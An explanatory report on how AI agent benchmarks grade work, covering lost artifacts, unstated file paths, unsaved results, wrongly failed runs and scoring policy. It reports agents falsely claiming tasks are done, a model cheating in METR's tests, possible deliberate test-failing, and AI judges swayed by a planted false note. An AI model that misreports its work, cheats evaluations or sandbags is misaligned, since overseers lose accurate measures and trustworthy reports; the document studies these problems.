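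Some tasks use companion containers, for example to run a database. Version 0.7.1 shuts these down along with the agent's container, so if the task was to correct records in that database, the corrections disappear before grading. The instructions list three options, none of them a clean workaround: waiting for a fix to Harbor, continuing to grade in the agent's container, or taking the measurements while the agent's environment is still running and saving them to a file. Terminal-Bench 3.0 accepts database snapshots and virtual machine images among its listed files, which preserves stored data but not the running service. Prime Intellect's own software for running Harbor tasks can collect evidence from companion containers before separate grading.

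Prime Intellect's software limits the total size of the collected files to 32 MiB by default. A trained AI model or a virtual machine image can easily exceed that, so the person running a task that produces one has to raise the limit.

In Harbor's configuration format, every line below a section heading belongs to that section. If the `artifacts` list appears below `[verifier]`, Harbor 0.7.1 drops it without an error, and the grader receives no files from any agent. The mistake is easy to make because the closing checklist in the conversion instructions describes the list as part of the `[verifier]` section, contradicting a warning earlier in the same document. A missing destination folder is easier to notice because the upload stops with an error message.

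To catch such faults, the instructions require a trial run with the task's reference solution, which should pass, and another with an agent that does nothing. If the reference solution fails after the conversion, the harness has probably lost something on the way to the grader. But this check can't detect when the task fails to mention the path where the grader looks. Whoever wrote the reference solution knew that path, so the reference solution passes while a correct solution saved elsewhere fails.

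Separate grading lets the harness store the collected files and grade them again after someone corrects the tests, without rerunning the agent. If the agent left a correct answer somewhere that wasn't on the list of files to collect, the stored files don't contain it. Prime Intellect's software, however, keeps the collected files in memory for grading and leaves them out of its saved records.

### What automated audits found about paths

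In 2026, two research teams used AI models to look for faults in benchmark tasks. The models read each task's instruction alongside its grading script, because comparing them can reveal a file path that only the script mentions.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One agent gathered the files for each task, and a second, running Claude Opus 4.7, searched them for faults. The second agent had to imagine giving only the task's instruction to five experienced developers and judge whether most of them would produce something that passed the tests. The audit found a major fault in 25.7% of tasks.

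That figure includes wrong reference answers, missing software and many other problems. The audit sorts faults into instruction, environment and evaluation, so it doesn't count path faults separately. Some of the findings are also mistaken. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major ones, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%.

A count is possible for Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 tasks. To test their auditor, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had corrected independently. Six of the 21 concern a path, the layout of files or the contents of a folder:

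| Task | What the tests required |
|---|---|
| `build-pmars` | Source code arranged in a particular folder structure that the instruction didn't ask for |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | A settings file at a path that was ambiguous between the instruction and the tests |
| `hf-model-inference` | One of two standard layouts for a saved AI model |
| `install-windows-3.11` | A control connection at an unstated path |
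| `polyglot-c-py` and `polyglot-rust-c` | A folder containing the source file and nothing else |

These six faults affected about 7% of the benchmark's tasks. The auditor found four of them exactly and the other two in part, but missed four of the other 15 faults. Faults involving paths may be easier for it to find because it can compare the path in a script with the one in the instruction, though six cases are too few to be confident.

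In the two polyglot tasks, an extra file caused the failure. An agent that compiled its program to test it, then left the compiled version beside the source, would fail even if the source was correct.

The Windows task asked the agent to run Windows 3.11 in QEMU, a program that simulates a computer, and to let other programs send it keystrokes. QEMU offers several ways to do this, but the test tried only one, a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. The reference solution used that path, but nothing in the instruction pointed to it. A human reviewer agreed that this was a major fault.

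*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found fewer path faults in its audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 faults, including a wrong path for saving the output and an instruction that named the wrong input file. The team tried five AI models as auditors. When the models could also see programs that agents had written for the tasks, four identified the output path fault exactly and the fifth identified it partly.

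The team reported no path faults in 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. This is expected because BIXBench's graders check the answer to a question, and it usually doesn't matter where the agent saved a file. The auditors also had instructions to leave out details that an agent could discover while working, such as file names. An agent couldn't discover an output path that appears only in a hidden test, but an auditor could have left one out by mistake.

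These counts come from benchmarks with different kinds of tasks, and from faults that someone had already noticed or confirmed, so they don't give a general rate. They also don't show how many runs failed because of a path fault. Terminal-Bench (2026) eventually corrected 28 of its 89 tasks, and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that scores rose by up to 12 percentage points. But the corrections also dealt with changed downloads and insufficient computing resources, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of path faults alone. Both teams audited tasks, whereas *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited passing runs for false positives.

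When a test expects a path that the instruction doesn't state, the path can be added to the instruction, or the test can be made to accept other locations. Under the version rules that Terminal-Bench adopted with release 4.0, correcting old scores requires new runs if the instruction changes, but only regrading of stored results if the tests change. The Windows task would need new runs either way, because a more flexible test would have to find QEMU's control connection while QEMU was running, and stored files don't include a running program.

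## Results that never reach the saved record in applications and documents

Most office applications have no equivalent of Git, which can show where a code change is. An agent working in them can finish a task on screen without changing any file or record. Suppose an operator asks an agent to correct a price in a spreadsheet and email the file to a client. The agent types the right price but doesn't save, so the file on disk still has the old one. It attaches that file to an email but doesn't send it, so the email stays in the Drafts folder. The client receives nothing, even though the agent's screen shows a correct spreadsheet and a finished email.

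| Where the result is | What a grader that reads files finds | What a grader that reads an application's records finds |
|---|---|---|
| In an open window, unsaved | The old version, or no file | The old record, or none |
| In a draft | The draft, if the application stores drafts as files | The draft, which can pass for a sent message unless the grader checks its status |
| On the wrong device or in the wrong account | Nothing, unless it also reads that device | Nothing, unless it also reads that account |
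| In a side note, with the main document unchanged | Both the new and the old version | Both, if it reads the note as well |

A grader can catch more of these errors by reading everything an application stores. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger, and gives its grader access to all their data. A run passes only if all the data matches the target. If an agent adds an event on the wrong day, then adds it again on the right day without deleting the first, the run fails. A grader that checked only for the correct event would pass it. But this method needs full access to the application's data, which a tester rarely has with a commercial email service.

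### When the harness presses Save

In the OSWorld desktop benchmark, agents operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard. After the agent stops and before grading starts, the harness can take further steps, such as bringing a window to the front, saving a file or reopening an application (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *OSWorld*, 2024).

One task asks the agent to make the text on a slide bold, then enlarge and underline the title. The instruction doesn't mention saving. Once the agent has finished, the harness does the following:

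1. It brings the presentation's window to the front, finding it by its exact title.
2. It waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S.
3. It waits again, then copies the presentation from a fixed path on the desktop.
4. It compares the copy with two reference versions and accepts a match with either.

An agent that formats the slide correctly but never saves it can therefore pass. Other OSWorld tasks leave saving to the agent. In one task described in OSWorld's documentation, the user wants a web page saved as a PDF on the desktop under its default filename. The harness has no saving step for this task and reads only that path, so a correct PDF in the Downloads folder would fail. In another task, the agent has to search the web for the contents of a spreadsheet cell, and the grader reads the address of the browser's active tab. This task requires no saving, but an agent that closed the tab after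 searching would probably fail.

With the automatic save, the harness saves the file instead of the agent. The agent's job ends when the open window shows the right content, so the pass rate measures only editing. That seems fair for the slide task, because the instruction asked only for formatting. Without the automatic save, a FAIL could mean either that the agent can't format a slide or that it didn't save. Scale AI's *Task Components*, a guide for people who write tasks for another test platform, also recommends saving before grading, because most applications don't save automatically.

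If the instruction had ended with "and save the file", the harness's save would produce false positives, since the grader couldn't tell whether the agent had saved the file itself. Operators can also misread the score, because an agent that passes this task may still lose its edits in an office, where nobody presses Ctrl+S after the agent finishes. OSWorld's *Server setup* calls for disabling certain auto-save features on the test machine, which makes the harness's save more important.

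A save step can also damage correct work. Suppose an agent starts editing a document in an application window, gives up, and corrects the file with a script instead. The window still contains the half-finished version, and pressing Ctrl+S could overwrite the corrected file with it.

An OSWorld task to increase a photo's contrast has a similar weakness. The harness exports whatever picture is open in the image editor under a new name, then checks that the exported copy has more contrast than the original file. If the agent had already exported its improved picture over the original, the two files would have the same contrast and the run would presumably fail, even though the instruction didn't forbid overwriting.

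A slow machine may also not finish saving a file before the harness copies it. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the benchmark's maintainers adjusted the delays between actions for different types of machine as part of fixing about 300 reported problems. In June 2026 they released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, which may divide the work differently.

### Results on the wrong device or never stored

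Tasks that involve several devices give an agent more places to leave its work. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of 6,140 such tasks. The devices are Android phones, Linux computers and a simulated smart home, with up to four in one task. An agent might have to read a verification code on one phone, find a contact on another and submit both in a browser on a computer. Scripts then inspect the files, messages, notes and device settings that the task required, and a run succeeds only if every required condition holds.

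The team tested five systems on a fixed selection of tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per task. Four were AI models working directly: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The fifth, UFO³, uses GPT-5.5 to divide a task among separate agents for each device. Success rates ranged from 9.5% to 12.5%. In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent had declared the task complete. The other failed runs ran out of steps or time.

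Li and colleagues report percentages, but these all fit a selection of 200 tasks, or 1,000 runs across the five systems. That implies 887 failed runs, 517 of them with a false completion claim. The team sorted those 517 into five categories:

| Main fault | Share of false completion claims | Implied number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The output or device setting exists but is wrong | 45.1% overall | 233 of 517 |
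| Conditions on two or more devices remain unmet | 25.7% overall | 133 of 517 |
| The agent never attempted a required step | Up to 20.4% (UFO³) | 20 of 98 |
| The agent didn't confirm that the result was stored, and it wasn't | Up to 19.7% (GPT-5.5) | 26 of 132 |
| The agent used the wrong device or location | Up to 11.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 12 of 109 |

The last three rows give the figure for the system with the highest share. Together, those three categories account for the remaining 151 runs.

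An agent can write its result to the wrong phone, virtual machine, folder or part of an application. In a typical case, the source file is on one Linux computer and the result belongs on a second, but the agent creates it on the first, where it has just been working. Li and colleagues suggest that over a long run, an agent can default to the device it used most recently instead of the one the user named. With UFO³, the mistake can happen earlier, when the planner assigns a step to the wrong device. The agent on that device then carries out the step as instructed.

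These runs were correctly graded FAIL because the task named the device. But the misplaced results may have had other errors too, so the number of runs in this category isn't a count of correct work left in the wrong place. Checking the results would require the recorded steps of each run, since the harness deletes the agent's output after grading.

Since no system exceeded 11.0%, wrong locations account for at most about 6% of all 887 failures. The true figure could be somewhat higher because each run is categorized only by its earliest major error. A run with several faults, including a note on the wrong phone, may be counted in another category. Even so, wrong content was a much more common problem than wrong location.

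Failures to confirm that a result was stored typically happen like this:

1. The agent types a note on a phone and taps Save.
2. The screen looks plausible, or the agent doesn't look at it again.
3. The agent declares the task complete.
4. The grader looks for the note and finds none.

The same thing happens with messages that never appear in the conversation and forms that never reach the server. Reopening the note or conversation would reveal the problem while the agent still had time to fix it. The 19.7% doesn't measure how often GPT-5.5 skips this check, because the category excludes runs in which it skipped the check but the save worked.

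Some agents got stuck at the same point without claiming success. Of the 370 runs that used up their budget, about 129 (34.9%) failed while creating, saving, sending or changing something on the target device. One agent had the content for a note but couldn't get out of the file-creation dialog. Another had filled in a web form but couldn't confirm its submission. A person watching the screen might judge such a run nearly finished, but the stored records that a grader reads are the same as if the agent had done nothing.

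### Scoring the result and the report separately

An agent can also reach the right result and never report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a test that scores the result and the report separately. The agent moves through a simulated house, doing tasks such as turning on a lamp. It sees only what a camera at its position would show and is not told whether its actions worked. To finish, it must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open".

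Each run gets two scores of 0 or 1:

- **World-state completion (W)** is 1 if the task's goal condition is true in the simulator when the run ends.
- **Benchmark success (B)** is 1 if W is 1, the agent's last action is a report, and the report's status matches the true state.

B can't exceed W. Averaged over many runs, W − B is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal but didn't correctly report it. The main comparison covered 20 models on 1,000 tasks. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives B divided by W.

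| Model | W | B | W − B (points) | Reached goals correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 98% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 84% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao's B is more than twice as high. A benchmark that published only B would make InternVL look much worse at household tasks than it is. InternVL reached the goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of them it never submitted a report and mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out.

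A large gap shows that an agent often does the task without getting credit. The FAIL grade is still correct because the instructions require a report.

A small gap doesn't show that an agent's reports are reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 has a gap of 4.1 points, yet it submitted a false report in 69.9% of all runs. Most of these false reports came from runs where it hadn't reached the goal, so W and B were both 0 and the gap was unaffected. An agent that honestly reports failure also gets 0 on both scores, so neither the gap nor B distinguishes it from one that falsely claims success. Chen and colleagues therefore count false reports and missing reports separately.

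The gap between W and B can also come from a model's choice of words. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small robotics model, scored 94.4% on W and 0% on B in tasks that ask whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. It answered only "success" or "fail", which the grader doesn't accept for those questions. This mismatch accounts for about 12 points of the model's overall 12.8-point gap.

Helping an agent to act doesn't necessarily help it to recognise when it has finished. In a further experiment, the team told agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini's W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0, since it already reported most of the goals it reached. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often submitted no report, and its B rose by only 0.9 points.

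It is unclear how well these figures transfer to office work, because the agents worked in simulated houses without confirmation messages, whereas an email program usually shows when it has sent a message. The distinction between W and B still applies to office work. A grader that reads only the saved spreadsheet measures something close to W, while an operator who waits for a message before opening the spreadsheet experiences something closer to B.

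### Corrections that stay in a note

In longer projects, an agent can save every file in the right folder and still leave a correction where it has no effect. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 11 professional projects, including a financial investigation, an audit and an interior design. The team reconstructed the projects from real materials with 13 experts. Each project has 6 to 21 subtasks, and new documents and client feedback arrive along the way. Agents build on their own earlier files, so a mistake can spread unless they correct it.

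In the financial project, feedback corrected a payment planned for 2026 from CNY 48.4 million to CNY 42.5 million. The agent running GLM 5.2 entered the right amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the capital spending schedule. Other calculations took the payment from that schedule, so they continued to use a figure about CNY 5.9 million too high.

A grader that searched the workbook for the new amount would find it and might record a PASS. A person who read only the change note would probably also believe the agent had made the correction. Reading the payment in the schedule, or recalculating a total that depends on it, would reveal the error.

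The agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash made a similar mistake in a data project. It wrote in the closing memo that some calibration data had arrived and that the remaining step was to run the model in the next scheduled window. But it still listed the missing data as the current obstacle in the task register. A colleague who opened only the register would go looking for data that the project already had.

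In two other cases, agents recorded a change in one place and contradicted it in another:

- **Audit:** GPT-5.6 Sol stated in the summary that nobody had verified whether a set of records was complete. In the detailed workpaper for the same control, it still claimed a complete sample.
- **Interior design:** DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded that the client wanted a chest of drawers instead of a dressing table. In the final list of decisions, it kept the dressing table and the follow-up work for it.

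Liu and colleagues chose these cases as examples and don't report how often such conflicts occur, but one result from the audit project gives some idea. All seven systems met the four criteria that directly addressed the reviewer's comments. Only four systems passed the related check that the changes had reached the other affected files, and only one passed the check that a reader could trace the changes between files.

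The overall scores are weaker evidence. Every system scored lower on its final package than on its subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points on average, and the best final score was 65.0 out of 100, from Claude Opus 5. But the final grading also requires the package to be consistent and ready for use, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the agent lost or forgot earlier work.

Agents sometimes repaired such problems themselves. In a forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5 scored 0 on the second subtask because it hadn't submitted a required workbook of reconciled transactions. During the third subtask, it noticed the file was missing and rebuilt the 3,327-row workbook from intermediate results it had kept. Later analysis could then use the workbook, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest final score on that project, 84.1.

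## Correct work marked as failed

A harness that drops a file or a grader that reads the wrong record can cause correct work to be marked as failed. Estimating how often this happens requires judging again each run in a sample that a benchmark recorded as failures.

### A second look at 150 failures

Dong and colleagues did this for five computer-use benchmarks in the audit mentioned earlier. They used published runs that included every action and screenshot, and ran no agents of their own. Runs on four web benchmarks came from AgentRewardBench, a public collection, and runs on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, came from the released results of three agents. The team alternated between agents, or between application types for OSWorld, so that none would dominate the sample. This gave 158 recorded failures. The team used eight of them to settle its labelling rules, then set those eight aside.

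Each of the other 150 runs received one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task or unclear. The labelling had three stages:

1. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs independently.
2. Two groups of people labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed.
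3. The human labels decided those 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups disagreed. For the other 46, the models' shared label stood.

| Benchmark | FAILs audited | Genuine failure | False negative | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
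| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **150** | **122** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

Dong and colleagues call 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, made up of 16 false negatives (10.7%) and 7 broken tasks (4.7%). The 95% interval for the false negatives alone runs from 6.7% to 16.6%. The samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank them. Even WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

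The interval accounts only for sampling error, but the labels are uncertain too. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Those runs are harder than average because they include every run on which the models disagreed, but the final figure clearly depends on who judges the runs. It also depends on what the judges can see. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

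At most 11 of the 16 false negatives, and possibly none, involve work that was somewhere the checker didn't look. The five on WebArena came from matching the text of answers. In one, the agent had to find which of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. It listed all five posts correctly but was still marked as failed. The eight on OSWorld were valid solutions that the checker didn't anticipate. Some may have left the right result in a file or setting that the checker didn't read, but the paper doesn't describe any of them that way. It gives no cause for the three on VisualWebArena.

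In one of the broken tasks, an AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant got an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on another. Another task, from OSWorld, required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The audit can't measure false positives. A benchmark in which 10.7% of FAILs are wrong could have just as many wrong PASSes, or none.

### Tool-calling and coding benchmarks

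*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks of tool calling, in which an agent completes a request by calling functions such as "cancel reservation". Three experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 runs, both passing and failing, and disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | How it grades | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
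| τ²-Bench | Compares databases and checks the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Compares function calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | AI judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | AI judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

These are shares of all verdicts, so they aren't comparable with Dong and colleagues' share of FAILs. The paper reports the direction of the errors only for τ²-Bench, where eight were false negatives and three were false positives.

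In one of the eight, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost in total. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected function calls and left the database in the right state. The grader failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In one of the false positives, a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without returning anything. The run passed because the grader checked only that the database was unchanged.

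Many of BFCL's errors come from checking too much of the system's state. The grader compares whole records even when the task concerns only a few fields, so an irrelevant difference, such as a punctuation mark, can fail a run. In a sample of 50 multi-step tasks, 20 of the 25 failures were labeled "state mismatch". That label covers both agents that skipped a required action and agents that did what the user wanted.

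An AI judge's verdict can also change between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the number of passes ranged from 55 to 73 out of 95. The judge writes new criteria for each task in every run, but the agent's behaviour also varies, so the judge doesn't account for the whole spread.

The team then built its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Scripts first check that the required changes exist, and an AI judge rates only things like the quality of the agent's messages. Experts agreed with 401 of the benchmark's 420 verdicts, and the other 19 all marked correct work as failed. The paper reports this as 95.5% agreement, higher than for any of the four benchmarks it audited. But only 74 of the verdicts were FAILs, so about 26% of the FAILs were wrong.

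The evidence on coding benchmarks is mixed. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review 31 patches that SWE-bench's tests had rejected. The patches covered 27 bug reports, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of them (3.7%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had already screened for unfair tests.

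OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-Bench. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks and a review by software engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. One common fault is tests that require details the instructions never mentioned, which causes working code to fail.

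The 30% figure counts broken tasks, not wrong verdicts, and includes tasks with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass, so it isn't a false-negative rate. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, these models must pass broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

Designers can remove some of these faults before anyone runs the benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WideSWE*, built 120 tasks that each require changes in several repositories. They relaxed inherited tests that depended on fixed file paths or exact error messages the task didn't require. They then checked that the revised tests still rejected the original code and accepted the reference solution.

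### What wrong FAILs do to a score

Let *P* be the reported pass rate and *f* the share of FAILs that are false negatives. If all the PASSes are right, the share of runs that met the requirements is

*P* + (1 − *P*) × *f*

If 10.7% of FAILs are wrong, as Dong and colleagues estimate, a reported pass rate of 60% becomes 60 + 40 × 0.107 = 64.3%. The ends of their interval give 62.7% and 66.6%. The correction is larger for low scores because they include more FAILs. It raises a reported 20% to 28.6% and a reported 90% to 91.1%.

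This calculation shows roughly how much wrong FAILs can lower a score, but it would be a mistake to apply it to another benchmark's scores. It ignores false positives, and in the first example, wrong verdicts on only 7.1% of the PASSes would cancel the correction. The share of wrong FAILs also varied from 0% to 21.7% across the five benchmarks, so the overall 10.7% depends on how many runs the team took from each.

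It differs between agents on the same benchmark, too. The results for Tool-Veritas, which gave each model 70 tasks, show how much:

| Model | PASS | FAIL | FAILs the experts overturned | Passes according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 4 | 0 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 8 | 4 (50%) | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 8 | 2 (25%) | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 9 | 3 (33%) | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 64 |
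| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 33 | 4 (12%) | 41 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat MiniMax-M3 by four tasks on the benchmark, but the experts' verdicts put them in a tie. A single correction applied to every model cannot reveal this, because it shrinks all the gaps by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged. Llama's share of wrong FAIL verdicts is low because it had few of them and failed many tasks outright. The numbers for each model are very small, and another 70 tasks might produce a different pattern.

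An evaluator who wants to correct an agent's score on a benchmark has to re-examine a random sample of that agent's own runs on it, including some that passed.

### A judge that guessed at another directory

AI judges can treat the state they inspect as uncertain even when it isn't. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the judge guessed at another directory and failed nine correctly sorted files. The experimenters had prompted this doubt by falsely telling it that a domain expert had reviewed the run and verified that the agent "DEFINITELY did NOT succeed".

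The judge passed the same run with complete confidence when it didn't have that note, but recorded a FAIL with 82% confidence when it did. It failed the run even though it had checked its own location and found that the "backup" directory was the workspace it was supposed to judge. The judge should have relied on this direct evidence that the files were in the right place, but it chose a guess that agreed with the expert.

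The study tested four judges on five sets of tasks. A false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge would otherwise have got right, depending on the judge and the tasks. Notes alleging failure did more damage than notes alleging success on four of the five sets, so this weakness probably produces more false negatives than false positives. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run flipped about one correct verdict in ten.

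The directory case was chosen to illustrate invented evidence, and the study doesn't count how often judges make up a location. The two Claude judges more often reached the right conclusion, stated it, and then deferred to the expert anyway.

Adding one line that told the judge not to trust earlier reviews cut the harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the cases in which a note corrected a wrong verdict from 30% to 12%. Telling the judge which directory counts might address this error while losing fewer of these corrections, though the study didn't test it.

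### The case for strict delivery

In all the cases so far, the run met the task's requirements and the FAIL was wrong. Undelivered work is harder to score. FAIL is the right verdict on delivery, but evaluators disagree about whether the agent should get any credit.

The argument against giving credit is that operators can't use work they don't receive. If a person has to search the agent's branches and move the right commit, that person has done part of the agent's job. If an evaluator does this before grading, the grade reflects the evaluator's help as well as the agent's work.

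*SWE-CC*, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents follow a project's rules, does not edit patches to make them gradable. Its paper, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), reports 8,000 runs, of which 61 got no verdict from the functional tests and were counted as unresolved. The agent caused most of these, for example by submitting an empty patch or leaving behind build files that clashed with the tests. The researchers also did not repair 36 runs in which a changed file wasn't valid Python, because doing so "would add work the agent did not do". The policy is easy to apply consistently, and so few runs lacked a verdict that it barely affects the score.

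There is also evidence that working code is often far from usable. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described how an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The instructions were clear about where to deliver the work. The agent had to create a branch with a given name, open a pull request against a specified branch, download the resulting patch to check that it contained the intended changes, and submit the pull request's address. METR had spent a few hours refining the prompt, mainly the parts about testing and version control.

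The agent passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed one pull request for each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had taken to do the tasks from scratch.

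The result shows that delivering work to the right place doesn't guarantee that an operator can use it. It isn't evidence about misplaced work, because these pull requests were where METR wanted them. If an evaluator also gives credit for a passing patch on a forgotten branch, the score becomes an even less accurate measure of usefulness.

The model in that experiment is old, and 15 reviews is a small sample. METR's larger study, published in March 2026, had four maintainers review 296 pull requests from five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. That adjustment is large because they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.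 After the adjustment, the models' merge rate was about 24 points below their test score.

METR doesn't take this as a limit on what the models can do, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Before the review, it also removed the agents' leftover debugging files by hand so they wouldn't count against the work, because nobody had told the agents to delete them.

### The case for credit

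Strict scoring makes less sense when a test is meant to measure whether a model can do something at all. Suppose a safety test asks an agent to break into a mock server and save the stolen passwords at a given path. The agent breaks in but saves them in its home folder instead. A FAIL suggests that the model can't carry out the attack, even though a criminal using the same model could easily find the passwords in that folder.

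METR (2024) built this concern into guidelines for testing models for dangerous abilities. The guidelines divide failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, such as a bug in the test software or a refusal that a little extra training would remove.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
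- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on others.

Evaluators should correct every spurious failure. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success. Once the final test has begun, they should leave real failures as they are. A score should reflect what someone could get out of the model with moderate effort, since a thief could retrain a stolen model and users will try many prompts. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail the specific test while keeping the ability.

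The failures that the guidelines list as spurious include failing to follow simple formatting and reading an ambiguous instruction in a reasonable way that the grader doesn't reward. Both are similar to putting a file in the wrong place, which the guidelines don't mention. They suggest that a person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and that the mistake should recur in the same direction.

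By that standard, only some failures caused by misplaced work are spurious. An agent that always saves to its home folder needs one extra sentence in its instructions. An agent that loses track of which of four devices the user named, as some did in *DevicesWorld*, is closer to METR's examples of real failures, which include struggling to use information from earlier in a task. Moving its file to the right device would hide a weakness that will probably show up elsewhere.

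METR acknowledges that its approach can overestimate a model if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. It described the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and hadn't tested whether the three categories are valid. Still, when an ability is dangerous, overestimating a model may lead to unnecessary precautions, whereas underestimating it may lead a developer to release a model it should have restricted.

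How evaluators score disputed runs can matter more than everything else in an evaluation. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Cheating is different from leaving a file in the wrong folder, but either number alone would have given readers a badly incomplete picture of the result.

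### The price of searching everywhere

Giving credit for misplaced work means looking for it, and a thorough search inflates the score. Suppose an agent leaves *k* candidate solutions in different places and each has a probability *p* of passing the tests, independently of the others. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each answer has a probability *p* = 0.3 of being correct, an agent that submits one answer passes 30% of the time. If it leaves four independent candidates and the evaluator passes it when any of them is correct, the pass rate is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With ten candidates it is 97%, although the agent is no better at the task.

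Real candidates aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands the bug will probably misunderstand it in all four patches, and if the four always pass or fail together, the rate stays at 30%. The true rate lies between 30% and the rate for independent candidates, and an evaluator has to grade every candidate to find it.

Searching also gives weak tests more chances to pass a wrong patch. If each wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four passes is 19%. Some of the hidden successes that a wide search finds will therefore be false positives.

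The simplest remedy is to grade only the result the agent identified as its answer. If the final message says the fix is on a certain branch, the evaluator checks only that branch. This keeps *k* at 1 and excludes an agent that wrote many patches but never recognised the good one.

For dangerous abilities, that rule can be too strict. Someone who wants to break into a server can try four attack programs and keep the one that works, so the 76% is the relevant number. It is less relevant when a wrong attempt has serious consequences or when the user can't tell which candidate is right. Either way, the evaluator should publish *k* with the result.

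### Two scores instead of one

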